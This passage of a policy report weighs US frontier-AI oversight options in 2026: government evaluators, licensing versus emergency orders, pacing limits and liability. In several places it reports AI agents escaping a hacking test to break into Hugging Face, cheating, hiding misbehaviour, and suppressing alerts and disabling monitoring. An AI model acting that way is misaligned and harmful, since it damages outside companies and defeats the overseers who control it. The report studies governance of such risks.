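Resident officials can still miss problems or become too close to the people they supervise, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how many years an inspector may stay at one plant. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a trading group there lost more than $6 billion. Access helps only if the company shows evaluators the right records and the evaluators ask hard questions.

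The small number of frontier developers strengthens the case for government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessor industry built from scratch. Financial auditing has room for competing firms and specialists because thousands of public companies need auditors, whereas five AI developers would have to support several IVOs, each with its own secure computers, cleared staff and test methods. A single government team would pay for those things once. It could compare all five companies' models using the same tests, and it would not depend on those companies for business.

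Resident evaluators would cost little by federal standards. If each of five developers needed 30 evaluators at a total cost of $400,000 a year each (both figures are invented), the government would spend $60 million a year on 150 people, well within the $100 million a year that the June draft proposed for CAISI. Recruiting them on federal salaries would be harder than funding them.

The government also has classified intelligence, weapons scientists and secure computers that no private auditor can match. According to the institute, it lacks access to the models, the latest test methods and the developers' talent. OpenAI's blueprint would fill that gap by having CAISI develop its methods with the companies. The institute calls this a design choice, because the government could instead acquire what it needs and test models on its own. Joint development would probably be quicker, but the companies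 would help write the tests they have to pass.

The strongest objection to relying on officials alone is that they face political pressure. Just as a private auditor may fear losing a client, a federal evaluator may fear a Commerce Secretary who wants a favored company's model released or a disfavored company's model delayed. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that worry credible. Congress could reduce the danger by having government evaluators do the main testing and a private IVO repeat a random sample of it, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. An official who skewed a result would then risk being exposed by an outsider.

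## Licenses and orders to stop a model

An evaluator who finds a dangerous model can only report it, so someone else needs the legal power to keep it off the market. Congress could require developers to get a license from the government before they release a model, or it could allow releases without prior approval and let the government stop a model by emergency order.

The choice between licensing and emergency orders matters most when officials are slow, short of staff or undecided. Their delay keeps safe models from users under a licensing system and allows dangerous ones to be released under a system that relies on emergency orders. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, while an emergency order normally puts it on the government.

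### Licensing proposals since 2023

Sam Altman brought licensing into the mainstream in May 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a short framework for a licensing system run by an independent body, but Congress did not enact it.

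By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint falls between his two positions. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore be effective only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

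Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require government testing of AI models before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who said such testing is important "but it is not enough". Ho wanted Congress to add reporting of harmful events, because some dangers appear only once a model is in use.

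California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill would not have required a license or relied on an official's order to stop a model. The developer would have judged the risk itself and faced the consequences in court if it judged badly.

### What the administration did in 2026

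On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for the secure release of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Bullock adds that the National Security Agency was to lead testing of the models' hacking abilities. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release and that the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

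Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. A security vulnerability prompted the decision, though people disagreed about how serious it was. It is hard to tell which users of a public service are foreign nationals, and Bullock writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could restore them on July 1, after 19 days.

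OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. Altman publicly called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Bullock and the think tank both call this de facto licensing. GPT-5.6 is the better evidence for that, because OpenAI held the model back until officials agreed. Fable 5 was already on the market when the government objected, so the June action worked like an emergency order. The Anthropic episode probably made the request to OpenAI more persuasive, since OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products for almost three weeks.

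OpenAI agreed to wait and no rule compelled it, as the administration can point out, but this also means that OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for officials to answer and no established way to appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Bullock notes that senior administration officials had themselves considered formal licensing, with mandatory approval modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold.

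### The main proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove what | Timing | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | New Commerce regulator, drawing on IVOs | Developer must win approval | Release waits for approval | Default rules, unless Congress changes them |
| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger under federal standards; separately, serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Model must meet the standards | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months | Default rules, unless Congress changes them |
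| FRONTIER Act (July) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | After a final order, with deference to the Secretary |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Model judged unsafe | The government | Developer may have to prove reasonable precautions | Not settled | Developer can sue |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a listed kind | Federal court | Commerce must persuade the court | Set by the court | The court decides from the start, without deference |

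The Administrative Procedure Act sets the default rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Under it, a court can overturn an arbitrary decision or order an agency to end an unreasonable delay. A developer that sued over a refused license would usually have to keep its model off the market during the case.

**MONITOR.** Schiff's bill would formalize the approval system that Hashim and colleagues say the Trump administration already runs in effect. In September Schiff had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside the companies, but his bill relies on IVOs. Much would depend on what happens when a review runs late. Releasing the model automatically, as in OpenAI's blueprint, means that a busy agency approves models nobody has finished testing. But if the model has to wait, a slow agency can hold it back for months without finding fault with it. Congress could let small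 updates proceed after a deadline and make new flagship models wait until their review is finished.

SAFE, the draft bill from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would give the Commerce Secretary two powers. Once federal safety standards exist, the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Until then, the Secretary could issue only emergency orders, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on December 2.

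The sequence makes sense because an official can make a finding about one alarming model sooner than an agency can write standards for all models. But Hashim and colleagues call 18 months "a very, very long wait", and Mythos appeared less than 18 months ago.

**The Senate draft.** John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan, its duty of care would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have to block models. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar insisted that government experts verify and test the models.

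Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. That would combine features of both systems, since a developer could release a model without permission but would have to produce evidence if the Secretary asked for it.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

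Under the June draft, if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The July bill lets the Commerce Secretary act first.

The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House text defines that as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be months away. A court might well require more, since "imminent" would otherwise add very little. The sponsors could resolve this by adding a sentence to the bill.

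The process has two stages, and a developer that fights the order would go through it roughly like this:

1. On day 0 the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. It needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time.
2. By day 3 the Secretary sends the order to four congressional committees.
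3. By day 10 the developer may ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. By day 45 the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. It lapses sooner if seven days pass after the hearing decision without a final order.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, without any cap on the number of renewals, but must make a new finding each time on the facts as they then stand.

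The Secretary cannot keep a model off the market by issuing one provisional order after another, because a second order on the same conduct requires materially different facts. The Secretary must also specify in each order what would end it. If the developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

An order can ban a model outright or only for particular users, uses or channels, and it can last only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could let only vetted network defenders use a model that is good at hacking.

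The bill's rules on court review are harder on the developer. No judge can review a provisional order until a final one exists, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Within the Commerce Department, the Secretary either decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. A developer could therefore lose a product for up to 45 days before any judge weighed the evidence. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. can hear the case, and it can suspend or overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary would need to have given a reasonable explanation for the order, which is easier than showing that the order was right.

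In an emergency, it is not unusual for officials to act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize rotten poultry from a cold-storage company before giving it a hearing. But a model is harder to assess than poultry, which a health inspector can smell, and officials may disagree for weeks about what the model can do.

Defying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of the violation, ten times the maximum for ignoring the bill's auditing rules. A person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

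These orders would be the only way a federal official could stop a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could sue to block any other attempt to do so. Under this rule, the June action against Anthropic would have been unenforceable if officials had based it substantially on such a risk. An official could still give a different reason, such as an ordinary espionage concern, and the developer would then have to prove that the reason was a pretext.

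### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's leaked draft would have a federal court decide whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make its own detailed case, whatever the independent evaluator had concluded. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. According to Stanciuc, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim adds that the draft is also written to prevent state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds.

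The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The government's lawyers would surely raise that harm, but the developer could still argue from the text that Congress wanted its losses to count for more.

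Hashim thinks the draft came from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". After June, Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. In ordinary federal practice, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, so involving one needn't be slow.

The bigger difficulty is that judges lack technical expertise. Courts defer to agencies partly because an agency knows its subject better than a judge does. Under this draft, a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's. The developer built the model and would usually know more about it than anyone else in the courtroom.

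Congress could combine the two approaches. The Secretary could stop a model at once, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the order would lapse after perhaps ten days unless a judge found that the evidence supported it. That would cut the period without court review by more than a month.

### Limits on pace

Licenses and orders deal with one model at a time, whereas a limit on pace would control how quickly a developer's models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability.

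Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It also reports that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

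The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the old model's help (all the numbers here are invented). Staff work at the old speed during the wait and at the new speed afterward.

| Waiting period | Days to build the next model if the new one doubles the speed | Days if it multiplies the speed by ten |
|---|---|---|
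| None | 60 | 12 |
| 14 days | 67 | 25 |
| 60 days | 90 | 66 |
| 90 days | 105 | 93 |

In the first case, Anthropic's 14-day wait sets the company back a week. In the second, it roughly doubles the time between models, but a new generation could still arrive every 25 days. A 60-day wait makes much more difference in the second case than in the first. This is useful in a safety rule, because it slows development only slightly while AI contributes little to research, but considerably if AI research begins to accelerate out of control.

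The rule would be hard to enforce. Engineers use AI models to write and check code all day, so an inspector would need to see which model did which work. A company might also call an experiment "product testing" and then use what it learned to train the next model. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would collect some of the relevant figures, but it sets no limit.

The SAFE AI Act would go further than a waiting period. CAISI could make developers "specify" and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

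A limit on capability growth requires an agreed way to measure capability, and none exists. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, as the Claude models trained below 10^26 operations show. The human-oversight requirement may be the most practical of the three, since an evaluator inside the company could check whether a person had approved a training run.

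Critics worry that a domestic limit would let China take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy American models' outputs and could steal fewer advances if American companies made fewer. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, but they don't try to measure that dependence in that passage. They present the proposals as tentative, the product of less than a week of brainstorming.

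### One dangerous model under each set of rules

Suppose a very large developer's testers find, a week before the planned launch of a new model, that it can break into the control systems of most electricity grids without human help. The managers want to launch on schedule. The model is above every computing threshold, and the company will run it on its own servers. Assume that each proposal is in force.

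| Rules | Who could stop the launch | How soon | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2026 | The administration, by request or through export controls | The day it finds out | No fixed limit; 19 days for Anthropic's models |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Immediately, if it has not yet approved the model | Until it approves |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Soon after finding out | While the order lasts |
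| SAFE AI Act, later | The Secretary, using the standards | Probably within a day or two | Until the danger is acceptable |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The Secretary, by provisional order | Perhaps Thursday or Friday | Up to 135 days before any renewal |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The government | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | After Commerce files a petition | As the judge orders |

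Most of these rules depend on somebody telling the government about the danger. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a dangerous ability becomes a reportable incident only if the model escapes, deceives its developer or does catastrophic harm. Before then, the Secretary would probably hear about it from the company's IVO. If the IVO decides on Tuesday that the risk is imminent and uses its full 72 hours, the referral arrives on Friday, and the Secretary could serve an order that afternoon without warning. If the IVO wants another week to study the results, the model goes on sale before the referral arrives.

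The 135 days in the table are a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final order. The company could shorten this period by fixing the problem, for example by building a filter that reliably blocks attacks on industrial systems. In the meantime, the Secretary could let electricity companies use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's resident evaluators might see the test result at the same time as the company. That early access is a bigger advantage of the bill here than any stronger power to block, because a Secretary who knew the result before launch could do more about this model, even with weak legal power, than one with strong power who read about it afterward.

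MONITOR works best if the discovery comes before approval. If the regulator had approved the model a week earlier, someone would have to tell the regulator about the new test, and it would have to reconsider. A licensing law therefore needs a duty to report new evidence and a quick way to suspend an approval, which is effectively an emergency order.

Anthropic's draft covers this case, since the danger comes from a cyberattack. Evaluators would have to report the danger within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act. But if that report arrived on Friday, government lawyers would have a weekend to write a detailed petition and persuade a judge before the launch.

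The result would be much worse if the company planned to publish the model's weights. Any of these regimes could stop publication before Monday if officials moved quickly enough, but by Tuesday thousands of people might have copies that an order to the developer would not recover.

### Blocking safe models and approving dangerous ones

Officials will sometimes block safe models and sometimes miss dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. If a licensing agency tested them all, caught a dangerous model nine times in ten, and blocked one safe model in ten, it would block about 2.8 models a year, 1.9 of them safe. An official with emergency powers, who acts only on strong evidence, might catch the dangerous model half the time and block one safe model in a hundred.

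If each wrongful block costs $2 billion in delayed benefits, licensing costs about $3.4 billion a year more than emergency orders and catches an extra 0.4 dangerous models. On these invented numbers, licensing is worth it only if a dangerous model would do more than about $8.6 billion of damage on average. That is well above the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm in most of the bills, but far below the cost of a serious pandemic. The calculation excludes the time that all the safe models spend waiting for review. Better tests would strengthen the case for licensing more than anything else, since most of its cost here comes from false alarms.

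Supporters of rapid release add that regulators lean toward refusal. An official who approves a model that later kills people will face a congressional hearing, while hardly anyone notices when a refusal delays a medical discovery by six months. The FDA's critics have made this complaint for decades. But regulators can also approve too readily, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An administration eager to win a race with China would put AI regulators under similar pressure to approve models.

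### Who gains from a license

Licensing favors incumbents even if officials treat every application alike. A large developer can keep selling its old model while the government reviews its new one, but a startup with one product and six months of cash may not survive the wait. Exempting smaller companies would help, but the government could then miss a dangerous model from one of them. Emergency orders are much easier on newcomers, because a company that never gets an order doesn't have to apply or wait for approval.

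Officials could also use either power to punish a company they dislike. An official can delay the company's license application without giving a reason, and the company may find it hard to prove the motive. An emergency order at least has a date, a signature and a stated basis that a court can examine. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding standards, accepts that the government needs a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment. The FRONTIER Act provides much of that procedure. Its weak point is the first 45 days, when the official who issued the order also controls the hearing.

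Officials may also never use an emergency power because they don't see an emergency. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Licensing handles this problem better, since a developer needs approval and even an indifferent official would at least have to sign it.

### Open weights and dangers before release

A license for an open-weight model is permanent in practice because released weights cannot be recalled. A cautious regulator would therefore demand much stronger evidence before approving one, and tests may not be able to provide it, so critics expect licensing to end open-weight release at the frontier. But this permanence is also the best argument for checking these models before release. Congress could require prior approval only for releasing weights and use emergency orders for hosted models. Most of the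 burden would then fall on researchers and small companies that depend on open models.

A license for release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act's tests and the FRONTIER Act's orders would both apply to internal use.

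Even these provisions might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended OpenAI's testing only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a break-in that hurt nobody might not have been enough to justify that finding. A rule on how securely developers must isolate their tests would have addressed the problem more directly, without requiring a license or an emergency.

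## Liability for harm

A rule on isolating tests would specify in advance what a developer must do. Liability law leaves that decision to the developer but makes the developer pay if someone gets hurt. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers before it releases a model, and *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) presents this incentive as the main appeal of liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules.

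### How damages change a company's choices

Most American accident claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, an owner is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. When several precautions are available, a court can compare the cost of each one with how much it reduces the expected harm.

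Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking ability, and the model would do $100 million of damage to other companies if it escaped. This figure is invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of escape | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Basic isolation | $2 million | 1% | $1 million | $3 million |
| Basic isolation and a second barrier | $5 million | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $5.5 million |

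Basic isolation costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. A second barrier costs another $3 million but prevents only $500,000 more in expected harm, so the negligence test does not require it.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. It would still choose basic isolation, which has the lowest total cost. But if the model escapes anyway, the developer bears the $100 million loss, which would fall on the victims under negligence.

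Strict liability also affects how many tests the developer runs. Suppose this test is worth $2.5 million to the company. Under negligence, the company spends $2 million on isolation and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it cancels a test that would have cost society more than it was worth. But strict liability can also deter worthwhile safety research, because the company would pay for the accidents while most of the benefits went to other people.

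Strict liability is easier for a court to apply because the judge does not have to decide how much isolation was reasonable. Few judges could decide that without relying on experts the two sides hired.

### When liability does worse than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has an advantage when a company understands its risks better than officials do, because the company can use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. It does worse when the harm exceeds the company's assets, when the company may escape a lawsuit, or when the regulator knows more about the danger.

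If a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a precaution that halves this chance would save society $5 billion on average. But the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so under strict liability the precaution would save it only $250 million on average. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the company will turn it down, even though the benefit to society is greater than the cost.

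A negligence rule gives this company a slightly stronger incentive, because the company owes no damages if it takes the precaution. It would spend up to $500 million (1% of $50 billion) on the precaution, which is still too little.

Some frontier developers are worth far more than $50 billion, and Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI. But much of a young AI company's value comes from expected profits, which could disappear after a disaster, when victims would need the money. A rich company can also limit its liability by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, because a parent does not ordinarily owe its subsidiary's debts.

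The chance of escaping a lawsuit reduces the incentive further. If victims had a one-in-four chance of identifying the responsible company and winning, the $250 million incentive would fall to about $63 million. Victims' chances are probably lowest in cases involving weapons, since a chatbot's contribution is hard to trace.

Shavell's point about knowledge currently favors liability because developers understand their models better than officials do, although the government knows more about some threats, such as foreign weapons programs. He concluded that a sensible system uses both liability and regulation. For frontier AI, liability suits harms that a company can pay for and victims can trace, such as most break-ins, but it is a poor substitute for regulation of catastrophic risk.

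### What a victim can claim today

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the harm. American courts have few precedents on agents that act without instructions. Ben Hayum of the think tank CNAS told Eastland that the law has not settled whether a developer must keep its models from helping to cause harm, or whether users share the blame for the instructions they give.

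It is hard to prove that a developer caused harm when another person was involved. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the Senate from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) warned that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act, or a change someone made to the model, as an intervening cause that ends the developer's responsibility. The victim could then sue only the criminal, who may have no money. Arnold also warned that courts may excuse developers for abilities that nobody foresaw. That excuse has become weaker since the summer of 2026, because a developer can now hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent leaving a hacking test.

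Many victims of a cyberattack would lose only money, which creates another obstacle to suing. In 2019 the California Supreme Court barred businesses near a leaking gas field from suing in negligence for lost trade, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. A shop that closed because an AI agent had shut down its bank might lose its case for the same reason.

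Product liability can help victims because it focuses on the defect in the product rather than the maker's conduct, but it may not apply to software. Arnold said that courts had avoided the question for more than a decade. Some have since begun to answer it. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, though it did not find the chatbot defective. Florida has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and two of its ten counts are for product liability, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports. The European Union settled the question with a 2024 directive that counts software as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026.

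Even a clear ruling that models are products might not have helped Hugging Face. Product liability law mainly covers products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the July Hugging Face break-in. The suit alleges public nuisance and deception (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

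A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole community has a right to, such as safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, endangering the public, critical infrastructure and institutions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). In the deception claim, he alleges that OpenAI promised safety while building models that cheated, hid their misbehavior and attacked other companies.

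Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own case.

OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. The first argument would carry limited weight in a negligence case. In 1932 Judge Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most of the industry did not use them. Hand wrote that an entire industry could lag behind what reasonable care required. California's claims are not for negligence, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI acted unreasonably may reason similarly.

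Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. California courts ordered paint makers to pay for removing lead paint from homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. The California precedent helps Bonta more, but the lead paint in that case was still on the walls. OpenAI can say that it has already dealt with its problem. Boone reports that Bonta counters with later evidence, OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

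The deception claim may be easier to prove if Bonta can identify specific promises that OpenAI knew were false.

The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and its claims had not been tested at trial. It still shows an advantage of general law. California's frontier AI statute did not cover the break-in, but public nuisance law has no computing threshold and can apply to a danger before anyone is injured.

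### What the federal proposals would change

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI. Claims could rest on defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue in federal court. The bill covers harm to businesses but does not list companies among those who could sue, so Hugging Face might have to rely on an attorney general.

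A plaintiff could prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill leaves undefined, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The developer could answer that no better design was practical or that someone else's changes caused the harm.

The bill makes deployers, the businesses that use or operate a model, liable in some cases so that fewer victims go unpaid. A deployer takes on a developer's responsibilities if it substantially modifies the model or intentionally misuses it. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, even an innocent deployer can be liable in its place. For example, if a hospital bought an AI system from a startup that later went bankrupt, the hospital could owe damages for the startup's mistake and have only a claim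 against a company with no money. This rule would encourage hospitals to choose solvent suppliers, but it would also favor the largest developers.

Developers could not use contracts to remove customers' rights under the bill. Victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Stronger state protections would remain in force. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, so it could apply to the Hugging Face break-in if a court accepted that an internal test counted. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* says that covering past harm raises concerns about fairness and due process.

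A newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, deals more directly with agents that hack. It would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that the bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause damage.

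These tests do not require proof that a machine intended to commit a crime. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on September 30 that existing hacking law could be hard to use because its intent requirement was written for humans. He recommended strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Hawley-Murphy bill would not impose strict liability, since a developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable.

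The following week, Representative Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions by a model that harm third parties. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious example, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to carry it out. The rule does not seem to cover a criminal who deliberately uses a model to break into a bank. The November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office mentions civil penalties and emergency orders but not who could sue or what defenses a developer would have. If reasonable care is a defense, the rule would be close to ordinary negligence. If it is not, the developer would bear the cost of every unintended action, and victims would not need to understand how the model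 worked.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) adopts strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and they could collect full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. The developers would then divide the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm. Users, universities and businesses that deploy the model would be exempt. A companion product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar the defense that a model "acted on its own".

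Opponents of developer liability object to holding developers responsible for misuse. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework under which developers would not be liable when a third party misused their tools. The law usually treats kitchen knife makers the same way. Unlike a knife maker, however, a developer that hosts its model can watch for dangerous requests and refuse them. Arnold argues that developers have the most control over whether powerful systems fall into the wrong hands, and would impose strict liability for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure. Congress could leave ordinary misuse, such as a fraudulent email, to existing law.

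### Insurance, a shared fund and safe harbors

Congress could require developers to carry insurance, as states do with drivers. Insurance would guarantee some money for victims even if the developer went bankrupt. It would also make the developer pay for risk before an accident, through its premiums. If a developer must carry $10 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of a loss that size, an insurer must charge at least $100 million a year to break even. Halving the risk would save the developer about $50 million a year, if the insurer could measure the improvement.

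Insurers have difficulty measuring the risk because they have no long record of AI accidents and must rely on the same uncertain tests as auditors. A badly priced policy could even make a developer less careful, since the insurer would pay for the damage. No insurer would cover a trillion-dollar loss, so compulsory insurance is mainly useful for accidents of moderate size.

Nuclear power offers a way to pool larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. In a serious accident, owners must give up most of their defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. In return, the act caps the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide whether to provide more.

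Five AI developers that each pledged $20 billion would create a fund of $100 billion, a tenth of the trillion-dollar loss in the invented example above. Capping liability at that amount would weaken the incentive for the company in the example to prevent an accident. The precaution that halved its 1% risk would save it only $100 million, compared with $250 million without the fund. But the precaution would also save each of the other four companies $100 million, bringing the total to $500 million and giving them a reason to demand better safety from their rival. This could create some of the shared exposure that helped self-regulation in nuclear power, although the companies would need legal permission to inspect one another. The public would still bear any harm above $100 billion.

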